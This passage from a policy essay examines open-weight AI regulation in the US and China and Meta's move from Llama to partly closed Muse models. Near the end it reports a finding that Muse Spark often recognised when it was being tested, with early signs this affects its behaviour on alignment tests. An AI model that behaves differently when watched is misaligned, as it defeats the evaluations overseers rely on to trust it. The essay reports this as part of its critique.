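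The public also can't read the rules. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give a non-profit key documents it had sued for, despite an agreement in September, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The large companies have seen the framework, but most open-source developers have not. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that this benefits the companies that already lead.

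### A gatekeeper, so far

The government exercises all of this power at the end of the process. Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to train, raised the money and set the release dates. The government then delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days and took Fable off sale for 19. These were serious interruptions for two companies in close competition, but the companies kept ownership of their models, and both models ended up on general sale.

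Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the government to go much further. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought superintelligence would be so decisive in war that no government would leave it to a start-up, and that companies could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies. He thought the companies might agree to join under heavy pressure, without outright nationalisation, and work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to pay for enormous amounts of compute.

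Some of Aschenbrenner's picture looks accurate. Security agencies did become involved once a model had frightening abilities, and the NSA now decides which models count as most dangerous. Three days after the June order, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to work with companies on protecting data centres. Aschenbrenner's description of companies that "volunteer" under pressure fits OpenAI's position in June fairly well.

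Aschenbrenner's central prediction has not come true. The companies have not merged into a national project, private investors still pay for the chips, and the public can buy models that he would have expected the state to guard. A secret project that admitted only Americans would also lose many of the people who know how to build the models. This problem came up in June, when the first order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from their own company's models and the department had to exempt them two weeks later. Still, the dates he predicted have not passed, and the government could change its mind if a model much more dangerous than Mythos appeared.

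### Why the June method fails on published weights

Every step the government took against Anthropic depended on the model being closed. If the company had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by the time the letter arrived three days later and could have run the model without the new classifier. Conner mentions a recent bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, but a kill switch works only where someone still controls the machine that runs the model.

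Export law has a similar gap. American rules generally do not cover technology that anyone can freely obtain. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. China's draft export controls of October 2026 make a similar exception. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is released, but only at the right chokepoints.

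In Anthropic's tests, one of the models that reproduced Fable's exploit code was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. For 19 days the US government kept Americans from using Fable, while a model that could do the same task remained available to anyone. The order was reasonable only if Fable could do much more than the task in the Amazon report. That may be true, but officials never showed it.

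The government therefore loses almost all its control over an open-weight model once the model is released. It is odd, then, that the White House left most open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. A 30-day review would be more useful for their models than for closed ones, because a developer can still correct a mistake with a closed model after release.

### Promote, protect, test or ban

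The US government has so far tended to encourage open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more support for them, including easier access to compute for start-ups and academics. The reasons were partly commercial, since open models suit companies with sensitive data, and partly geopolitical, since the United States would prefer that the world build on American models if it is going to build on free ones. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their weights.

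Advocates of open source welcomed the Action Plan, but Just Security noted that the executive branch has few resources and little influence in this area. The government can offer a university cheaper computing time, but it can't easily persuade a company to give away an expensive model. Its conduct in 2026 also conflicts with the plan's support for open models, because officials who want to be able to recall a dangerous model have a reason to prefer closed ones.

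A legal safe harbour would encourage publishing by protecting developers from lawsuits over what strangers do with their models, usually on condition that the developers had taken certain precautions. The case for it is that a developer can't see who downloads its weights, how they alter them or what they do next. Large companies can afford to defend themselves in court, but a university or small start-up may decide that publishing isn't worth the risk. The objection is that publishing is the one decision the developer fully controls and can never reverse, and it would have less reason to be careful if it didn't have to pay for any resulting harm. The conditions would matter more than the protection, and a safe harbour that required serious testing would be close to a safety rule.

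Safety requirements would make such tests compulsory. Since users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, testers have to act as an attacker would. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biological and hacking tasks and concluded that even then it did not reach the level the company classes as high risk. A law could require every developer above a certain size to do this and show the results to the government. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Critics worry about the cost to small developers, and testers can only find the dangers they think to look for. American rules also wouldn't apply to a Chinese company that publishes its weights from China.

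The strictest option is to ban open-weight releases above some level of capability. Supporters can argue that if officials judged Fable too dangerous in June, even with safeguards that Anthropic could monitor and improve, they should worry far more about an equally capable model without them. And since nobody can undo a release, waiting for proof of harm means acting too late.

A ban would first have to survive in court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Free speech is one of the difficulties. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which people write and read. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, so judges might treat them differently. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment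 Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. When officials license speech, the Supreme Court has required them to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge, a standard that a private letter would not meet.

How well the government could enforce a ban would depend on whom it was trying to stop. It could prevent most new American releases, because companies such as Meta and OpenAI have offices, assets and managers in the United States. It could also order American cloud companies not to host a banned model. Large companies would mostly obey, and the biggest models need so many expensive chips that few people could run them unnoticed. A narrower ban would be even easier to enforce. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese open-weight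 models out of federal contract work, which the government could do through its contracts.

A ban would do very little to stop a determined user, who could download a Chinese model from a foreign website, copy it to a memory stick and run a small version on a laptop. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would have the least reason to obey. Hospitals, universities and security teams would mostly comply and lose models they can run privately, including the kind that helped Hugging Face recover from its break-in. A ban could keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers only if the Chinese government also stopped its own companies from publishing models.

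## Does the Chinese government direct China's AI companies?

The Chinese government almost certainly could stop its companies from publishing models. In late 2020 it began a crackdown on the country's big internet platforms, and Bremmer and Segal both describe the Communist Party as in command of Chinese AI. But the power to stop companies doesn't mean the government tells them what to build, and so far officials seem to have encouraged open releases without ordering them.

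### Who owns the developers

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) profiled four of China's leading open-weight developers in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, and found that they had quite different backers. This suggests that China's AI effort is not a single state project, since the main developers in such a project would probably have the same owner.

| Developer | Models | Owners and main funders | Estimated value, late 2025 |
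|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen | Alibaba Group, a publicly traded company | $380 billion for the whole group |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | About $15 billion, though guesses ran from $1 billion to $150 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Private investors, including Alibaba and Tencent | $4 billion |
| Z.ai | GLM | Alibaba, Tencent and state bodies, among others | $5.6 billion |

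Z.ai has the closest ties to the state. It grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and has taken state money. The US government added it to an export blacklist in January 2025. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level government meeting only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention.

These companies compete, although Alibaba has invested in two of its rivals. Alibaba has plenty of compute and publishes models in many sizes, some small enough for a phone. It hopes people who start with a free Qwen model will later rent its cloud services. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less compute, and each concentrates on one main model. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no cloud business, so they help customers run their models on other companies' machines. More than a dozen Chinese organisations release strong open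 models, including Tencent, ByteDance and a non-profit laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

They also build on each other's work. ByteDance made a popular video-captioning model by fine-tuning an Alibaba model, and DeepSeek used distillation to train smaller models that started from Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody has to arrange this cooperation, because anyone may build on a model whose licence permits it, even though from outside it can look like a coordinated national effort.

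### What the government's plans ask for

The 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. It covered uses of AI in factories, hospitals, transport, public administration and the armed forces, and promoted open-source platforms and links between universities and companies. The government had already backed open source in the early 2000s, when it funded Red Flag Linux, an attempt to replace Microsoft Windows, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

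The AI+ initiative of August 2025 mainly promotes the use of AI, with targets for bringing it into science, industry, public services and government. It also calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem and encourages universities to count open-source contributions when they evaluate academics.

The AI+ initiative doesn't mention AGI, but the draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, has a passage, quoted by Luong, that calls on China to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence" through work on AI agents, robots and models that handle images and sound as well as text. The Chinese term can also be translated as "artificial general intelligence", which makes the passage sound more like the ambitions of OpenAI or Anthropic. Luong takes it to mean broadly capable AI that need not match human intelligence.

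"Explore" also suggests a weak commitment, since the government can set numerical targets when it wants to. The passage is better evidence of official interest in general AI than of a crash programme to build it. But many Chinese researchers think putting AI into robots and other machines is a likely route to AGI. A policy of spreading AI through factories could therefore serve both industrial aims and the pursuit of AGI, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which mattered more to the government.

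### Subsidies, registration and travel limits

The government supports AI companies in many ways, most of them indirect. Its education and research policies produced a large supply of engineers. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and those in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI. The government also subsidises API access to models and buys licences, partly because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software.

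Not all of this support has worked. Luong reports that data centres in the regions with cheap power were only 20% to 30% in use. The state has also paid for large public datasets and set up a national platform for registering public data. Yet Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered".

By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. Their use of the models gives DeepSeek a reason to keep officials happy, even if some of these agencies pay it nothing.

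Registration gives the state more direct control. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion in China has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator can therefore keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. But the rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they do not clearly give the regulator authority over weights that a company uploads for foreign developers. The state also restricts access to Hugging Face inside China, although Chinese companies publish their models on the site for users abroad. Alibaba runs a domestic alternative called ModelScope.

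Chinese technology companies have had some influence over the AI rules that bind them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, traced the development of two earlier sets of Chinese AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and on AI-generated media. The Party's worries about online content started the process, but mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies all helped shape the result.

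Controls on people are harder to document. Some DeepSeek executives reportedly face limits on foreign travel. If so, the state is treating them as a national asset even though it has done little to fund their work. After Meta bought Manus, an AI agent company founded in China and based in Singapore, in December 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly began investigating whether the sale had broken export rules.

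The Chinese government therefore has more ways to intervene in its AI companies than the US government has in American ones, but these powers don't amount to officials choosing what DeepSeek trains next.

### Did government support make the models open?

Luong makes the strongest case for the government's role, under the heading "State-Directed Open AI". Chinese open models in Epoch AI's database increased from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. The American total grew proportionally less, from 213 to 622. Luong notes that the Chinese increase corresponds with state funding and policy support.

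But the government had favoured open source for about two decades before the jump, so its support can't easily explain why the jump came after 2022. In autumn 2022, the United States also restricted chip exports to China, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies differed in how they responded to the same official encouragement. Baidu's chief executive praised closed models for years, and the company did not publish its main Ernie models until June 2025.

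Meinhardt and colleagues conclude from policy documents, earlier research and company histories that government support played a substantial role but was "not the sole determinant" of success. This evidence can show that the state helped, but not how many of these models would have stayed closed without that help. They also found that the support mostly created favourable conditions and seldom took the form of direct subsidies to open-weight developers. Their more cautious judgement seems right to me only in the limited sense that the DeepSeek case requires it. DeepSeek's releases did most to make Chinese openness famous, and the company developed them largely with private money.

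Luong argues more broadly that the Chinese government would want open models because they drive two feedback loops. In the first, companies publish models, other developers improve them, and the next models build on those improvements. In the second, factories, logistics firms and robot makers use cheap open models, which produces data that isn't available on the internet and that developers use to build better models. Small, specialised models connect the two loops, because a factory can fine-tune and run one without the most advanced chips. US export controls therefore do little to slow the second loop.

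The evidence for the first loop is good. Developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by the end of 2025, and ByteDance's captioning model shows one company improving on another's work. The evidence for the second is much weaker. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI trained on camera data cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This example doesn't show that the factory's data improved anyone's general model, and Tang's complaint about scattered data suggests that this is difficult. Luong also leaves open whether China chose openness or was pushed into it by a lack of chips.

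### Did chip controls and mistrust push companies to publish?

A company that is short of chips can't serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres. If it publishes the weights, the customers or their hosting companies supply the compute. Publishing also helps with mistrust, because foreign customers can use the model without sending their data to China.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of such a response on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted how often developers copied code projects into their own accounts in the weeks around the US CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the US chip export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For projects related to language models, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group and by 0.012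 in the American group.

The researchers inferred each developer's country from the time of day, assigning copies made in the first 18 hours to China and those made in the last six to the United States. If the times are in UTC, GitHub's standard, the Chinese group also includes copies made during most of the European working day. An increase spread evenly around the clock would look three times as large in the Chinese group as in the American one. The measured increase was about 12 times as large, so the method may not explain all of the difference, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

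Copying code shows that developers wanted open tools, but not why Alibaba or Moonshot decided to publish weights, and Jin and colleagues describe their results as an association, not proof of cause. They also found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers shifted further than Americans towards compressing models, fine-tuning them efficiently and running them on small devices. This fits the view that chip shortages made Chinese developers more efficient, but that doesn't by itself explain why they published weights, since a company can keep an efficient model closed.

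### Or was it ordinary competition?

Commercial motives best explain how individual companies behave. A little-known laboratory that publishes a strong model gains a reputation, which helps it hire researchers, raise money and find customers. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up with widely downloaded models, raised $619 million when it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day of trading.

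Once a few companies publish good models, others find it harder to charge for similar ones. Baidu changed its strategy after DeepSeek's success. Licences also became looser. Alibaba had limited some of its 2024 models to research, and DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025 both companies released stronger models that almost anyone could use, change and share.

But American companies also compete fiercely, and most of their best models are closed. The difference may be how much a company loses by publishing its models. OpenAI and Anthropic can charge high prices for access to the most capable models. A Chinese company loses much less if its model is slightly weaker, its customers don't like paying for software and it has too few chips to serve the world. On this account, the chip controls and foreign mistrust left Chinese companies with less to lose by publishing,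 and competition gave them the reason to do it. Government support made publishing easier and, just as importantly, politically safe.

The government then made the companies' success a theme of its diplomacy. It presents open models as a way to share AI with poorer countries, in contrast to American export controls and closed models. That gives officials a reason to want more open releases, at least while they think the benefits outweigh the risks.

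### The export controls of October 2026

By the summer of 2026 officials were paying more attention to the risks. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought the rules might soon change, as models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. Reuters reported the same month that authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

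On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that the world should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that the government wanted both and had not decided how to balance them.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. They involve large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. In a Q&A published by 凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry explained how it would treat different ways of taking AI abroad.

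| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Share technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | No control |
| Offer a restricted model abroad through an API, website or app | No control |
| Publish restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Run a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
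| Install a restricted model on other servers abroad | Licence required |
| Export prohibited technology, such as AI-driven tools for generating malicious code | Banned |

The Chinese draft concentrates on technology that leaves the country and does not cover online access to AI models. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position on online access in June, when it counted foreigners' use of Anthropic's models over the internet as an export.

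The exemption for public technology covers models that companies have already released. But the developer of a new model that contains restricted technology would need a licence, although the ministry says approval would be almost immediate. This would be a light burden, but it would let officials intervene before publication, which the 2023 registration rules did not clearly do. Officials could later make the licence harder to get without creating a new system.

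The ban on tools for generating malicious code could matter more. The draft also restricts AI that helps find software flaws, and the best general-purpose models are increasingly good at both tasks. Officials could stop the release of China's most capable models if they applied the ban to any model with strong hacking skills, but a ban applied only to specialised tools would hardly affect companies such as Moonshot. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists other proposed bans, including one on the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

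The early signs were reassuring for the companies. The ministry had consulted the main companies before it published the draft. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). A social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported the news. It said companies could carry on with business "as usual", according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Registration also applies when a foreign buyer takes control of Chinese technology, so the ministry would get earlier notice of some deals like Meta's purchase of Manus.

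### Alibaba kept its largest model closed

In 2025 Alibaba sold access to its largest model, Qwen3-Max, while publishing the weights of smaller ones. Size alone doesn't explain why it withheld Qwen3-Max's weights, because Moonshot published Kimi K2 the same year, and both models had about 1 trillion weights.

The reported talks with officials and the draft export controls came a year later, so they can't explain Alibaba's decision to keep the model closed either. Alibaba did have a commercial reason. As China's leading cloud provider, it can rent out its best model on its own machines, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have no cloud business to protect. If Chinese models catch up with the best American models, more Chinese developers may find that they can charge for access, and they could release fewer open models without any order from the government.

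## Why did Meta give Llama away, and what did it get?

When Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, it expected benefits in return and had far fewer sales to lose than Alibaba does. Meta had no cloud business, and almost all its revenue came from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Alibaba can rent out its largest model through its own cloud, so publishing the weights would reduce its sales.

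### When giving a model away pays

Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper. For example, a company that sells ink gains when printers get cheaper. AI models are a complement to Meta's advertising. When models are cheap, people can make more videos for Meta's apps, and small shops can afford to design more ads.

Meta gains from cheap models whoever supplies them, though, so this doesn't explain why it would give away its own. That depends on two benefits and two costs. A release pays when:

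*savings from outside improvements + protection from dependence on a rival's model > model revenue forgone + help given to competitors*

Publishing Llama saves Meta money when outsiders fix faults, write faster software for running the model or find uses that Meta can copy. It also helps protect Meta from a rival whose closed model could become the standard, since that rival could then charge Meta high prices or stop it from offering certain features. In exchange, Meta gives up what it could have earned by selling access, and its competitors can build on the model too. Publishing doesn't add to the cost of training, because Meta needs the model for its own products and would train it anyway.

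The figures below are invented. They apply the condition to Meta and to a company that lives by selling access to its models.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Meta | Company that sells model access |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from outside improvements | +300 | +300 |
| Protection from dependence | +200 | +50 |
| Model revenue forgone | −100 | −3,000 |
| Help given to competitors | −150 | −500 |
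| Net result of publishing | +250 | −3,150 |

In this example, Meta faces a 10% chance each year that dependence on a rival will cost it $4 billion. Publishing its model halves that chance, which is worth $200 million a year on average. The other company sells $5 billion of access to its model a year. If it published the model, it would lose 60% of those sales, because hosting companies could offer the same model for less. Improvements made by outsiders would be worth as much to it as to Meta, but far less than the $3 billion a year in lost sales.

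If the other figures stayed the same, publishing would no longer be worthwhile for Meta once it could earn more than $350 million a year from selling access. Meta would also gain less from publishing if few outsiders used the model. And once Chinese companies publish strong models, Meta has an alternative to OpenAI's whether or not it releases anything, so releasing its own adds less protection.

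### From a leak to a strategy

Meta published the weights of its main models for about two years, stopped, and then started again with some of them.

| Date | Model | How outsiders could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers, until they leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published weights |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Published weights |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published weights |
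| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's apps, and an API for selected partners |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published weights |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Meta's API and coding tool |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published weights |

The first LLaMA had up to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as a way to help researchers who lacked large amounts of computing equipment. Researchers had to apply for access, but on 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on the web forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

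That June, two US senators sent Mark Zuckerberg a critical letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They complained that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, and that criminals would now have the model permanently. They also conceded that open models let more people find and fix faults and could keep a few large companies from dominating AI.

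The senators mentioned that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta therefore seems to have had a business reason for openness before it officially released any Llama weights to the public. The leak may have made the decision easier, since outsiders already had the first model, but there is no good evidence that it caused the change.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for both research and commercial use. Under the licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release needed Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse. Very few companies were that big, and several of them competed with Meta for users and advertisers. A start-up that passed 700 million users later would keep its rights. The licence also forbade anyone to use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve other large language models. Both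 clauses limited how much Meta helped its competitors. Fortune (2023) noted that the user limit fitted poorly with Zuckerberg's praise of open source.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept the user limit, but the ban on using Llama to improve other models lasted only a year. From Llama 3.1 onwards, developers could train other models on Llama's outputs, as long as they gave any resulting model they released a name beginning with "Llama". Meta in effect permitted distillation in return for publicity. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion weights, so its outputs were much better for training other models than those of the first LLaMA.

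Zuckerberg's essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published alongside Llama 3.1, gives commercial reasons that closely match the four parts of the condition. He wrote that Apple's rules for iPhone apps had constrained Meta's products, and he did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them. AI companies caught up with one another so fast that giving away one model gave up little lasting advantage. Meta also did not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", Zuckerberg wrote (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

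The Apple comparison is a better reason to build a model than to publish one, because a closed Llama would also have freed Meta from relying on OpenAI. Zuckerberg's reason for publishing was that Llama needed an ecosystem of outside tools and chips to stay competitive, which Meta could not create alone. Whether he was right depended on how much outsiders' work improved Meta's models.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

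Critics panned Llama 4, the next release, as a dud when it came out in April 2025, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta later admitted that it had boosted its published benchmark scores by testing special versions of the model that the public could not download. It was also accused of training Llama 4 on the test questions, which a Meta executive denied at the time (Fortune, 2026).

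Meta then spent heavily to recover. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. To staff it, Meta offered researchers at rival companies pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would bring new safety risks and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". This was at most a partial reversal, since according to Nolan he had said on a podcast in 2024 that a large jump in capability might make a model unsafe to publish.

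Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. It put the model into its own apps and gave selected partners a private preview of an API, so most outside developers had less access to it than to OpenAI's paid models. Muse Spark was far better than Llama 4. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it 52 points on its general index, compared with 18 and 13 for the two Llama 4 models at their launch, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher.

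Safety doesn't explain very well why Meta kept Muse Spark closed. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the model was within safe margins in every severe risk category Meta had measured, although that judgement assumed a closed release. Six months later, Meta published the weights of a newer version after some additional safety training. The commercial explanation seems stronger, because Meta had just spent billions on a model that people might pay for, which gave it a reason to keep Muse Spark closed that it hadn't had with Llama.

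In July Meta opened a paid API with Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that its price per token was a fraction of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for their leading models, and that only one comparably capable model cost less to run. The article points out that Meta can subsidise AI with advertising revenue, while its rivals depend on revenue from their models. Meta can therefore use a cheap closed service to push down the price of AI without publishing any weights.

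### Open again, except for the best model

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights distilled from the closed Muse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists scores on 12 tests of coding and multi-step tasks using software tools. Glimmer beat a Google model of similar size on all 12 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models on seven. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use by companies of any size.

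The same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta did this because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, its investors needed reassurance, and it could cite its openness when seeking support from users and the government.

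Meta was already selling better models when it released Muse Spark Open, the promised open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, on 15 October. It had launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would open that model, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it announced a larger and more capable series, in *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026), and kept the weights closed.

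Muse Spark Open is a huge model, with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) shows it running on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. A small business could run it on that hardware, but someone with an ordinary laptop could not.

Meta's own tests appear to support its claim to have the best American open-weight model. Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on one set of workplace tasks, about twice the scores of the open models from Thinking Machines and Nvidia (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). It also beat every Chinese model in the comparison at choosing and using software tools. But on a coding test it scored 76.4, behind three Chinese open models, the best of which scored 85.

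The new licence is stricter than Glimmer's. A company that sells Muse Spark Open as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in a year. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence prohibits military use and use in critical infrastructure. Under the G7's proposed labels, Glimmer would count as Open Weights AI and Muse Spark Open only as Weights Available AI.

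The change from Llama's licence reflects a change in Meta's business. Llama's limit of 700 million users mainly affected other giant consumer platforms. The newer licence's $20 million limit applies to companies that sell access to the model, because Meta now sells access to models too.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed, for reasons of security and performance, while offering good open alternatives. Releasing a model after a better one is on sale sacrifices less revenue and helps competitors less. Kitson also links the release of Muse Spark Open to the European Union's AI Act, which excuses open-source models from some paperwork. But Constantin points out that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, so it is a weak reason to publish a model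 that large.

### Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg gave a much grander reason for openness in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on the day of the Glimmer release. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg*, that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

Zuckerberg thinks that because people want conflicting things, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', and no amount of technical work could make it good for everyone. He thinks a balance of power would be safer, with many people directing AI systems that compete with and restrain one another. In his view, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent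 hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair the flaws in their own systems.

Zuckerberg concludes that it would be most dangerous for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He wants no restrictions on foreign open-weight models and fewer restrictions on the data American companies may train on. He also defends distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". To protect the public without delaying releases, he proposes that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models and provide engineers to help it repair critical systems.

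The court example works because both sides get the same tool and a judge decides between them. In other conflicts, attackers have an advantage that equal access doesn't remove. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a hospital's computers, while the hospital has to fix every serious flaw and install each fix without interrupting care. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more compute and sometimes better models, and he cites the Hugging Face clean-up, where defenders relied on an open model. He also expects AI to eventually make most code provably secure. But if safety requires defenders to have better models than everyone else, that is an argument for unequal access, at least for a time, because somebody must hold those models back from the public.

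Biological threats are even harder to defend against, because access to the same AI would not provide everyone with a vaccine. Zuckerberg admits there are few precedents for judging this risk. He suggests controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and adjusting the strategy if harmful cases appear. But adjusting the strategy then would be too late for any model whose weights are already public.

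The essay also conflates two ways of distributing AI. Meta can give billions of people access to a cheap assistant by running a closed model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, users also gain control, because they can alter the model and keep it even if Meta disapproves. Most of the essay's plans, including free versions and an auction for extra compute, distribute only access. Someone who uses Muse Wonder through Meta's API depends on Meta just as an OpenAI customer depends on OpenAI. Meta sells access to Wonder, so this doesn't quite contradict Zuckerberg's warning about companies that keep models for themselves, but Meta still controls the model.

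The argument is weakest on AI systems that improve themselves. Zuckerberg concedes that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined while using a small part of the world's compute. He proposes that companies devote most of their compute to people's own goals. Yet he argues that companies that don't put substantial compute into self-improvement will fall behind. Competition would therefore push companies away from the balance he recommends, and he describes no way to make them keep it.

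He also suggests that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, their makers will have solved alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. But more scrutiny doesn't prove that a model can be trusted if the model behaves well because it detects the scrutiny. Apollo Research, an outside safety group, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model the group had observed. Meta later found early signs that this awareness may affect the model's behaviour on a few alignment tests.

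Zuckerberg accepts that nobody should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He promises to give Meta's independent directors power over its safety criteria and a review of each release. This is more oversight than Meta had before, but he controls 61% of the shareholder votes, so he has great influence over who sits on the board.

Part of the case for open weights still holds despite these objections. A single company or government with far better AI than everyone else would be dangerous, and the senators who criticised the first LLaMA also worried about a few companies dominating the field. Open weights make that outcome less likely as long as the published models stay close to the best ones, but Meta's policy of withholding its best models makes that condition harder to meet.

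### What Meta gained and lost

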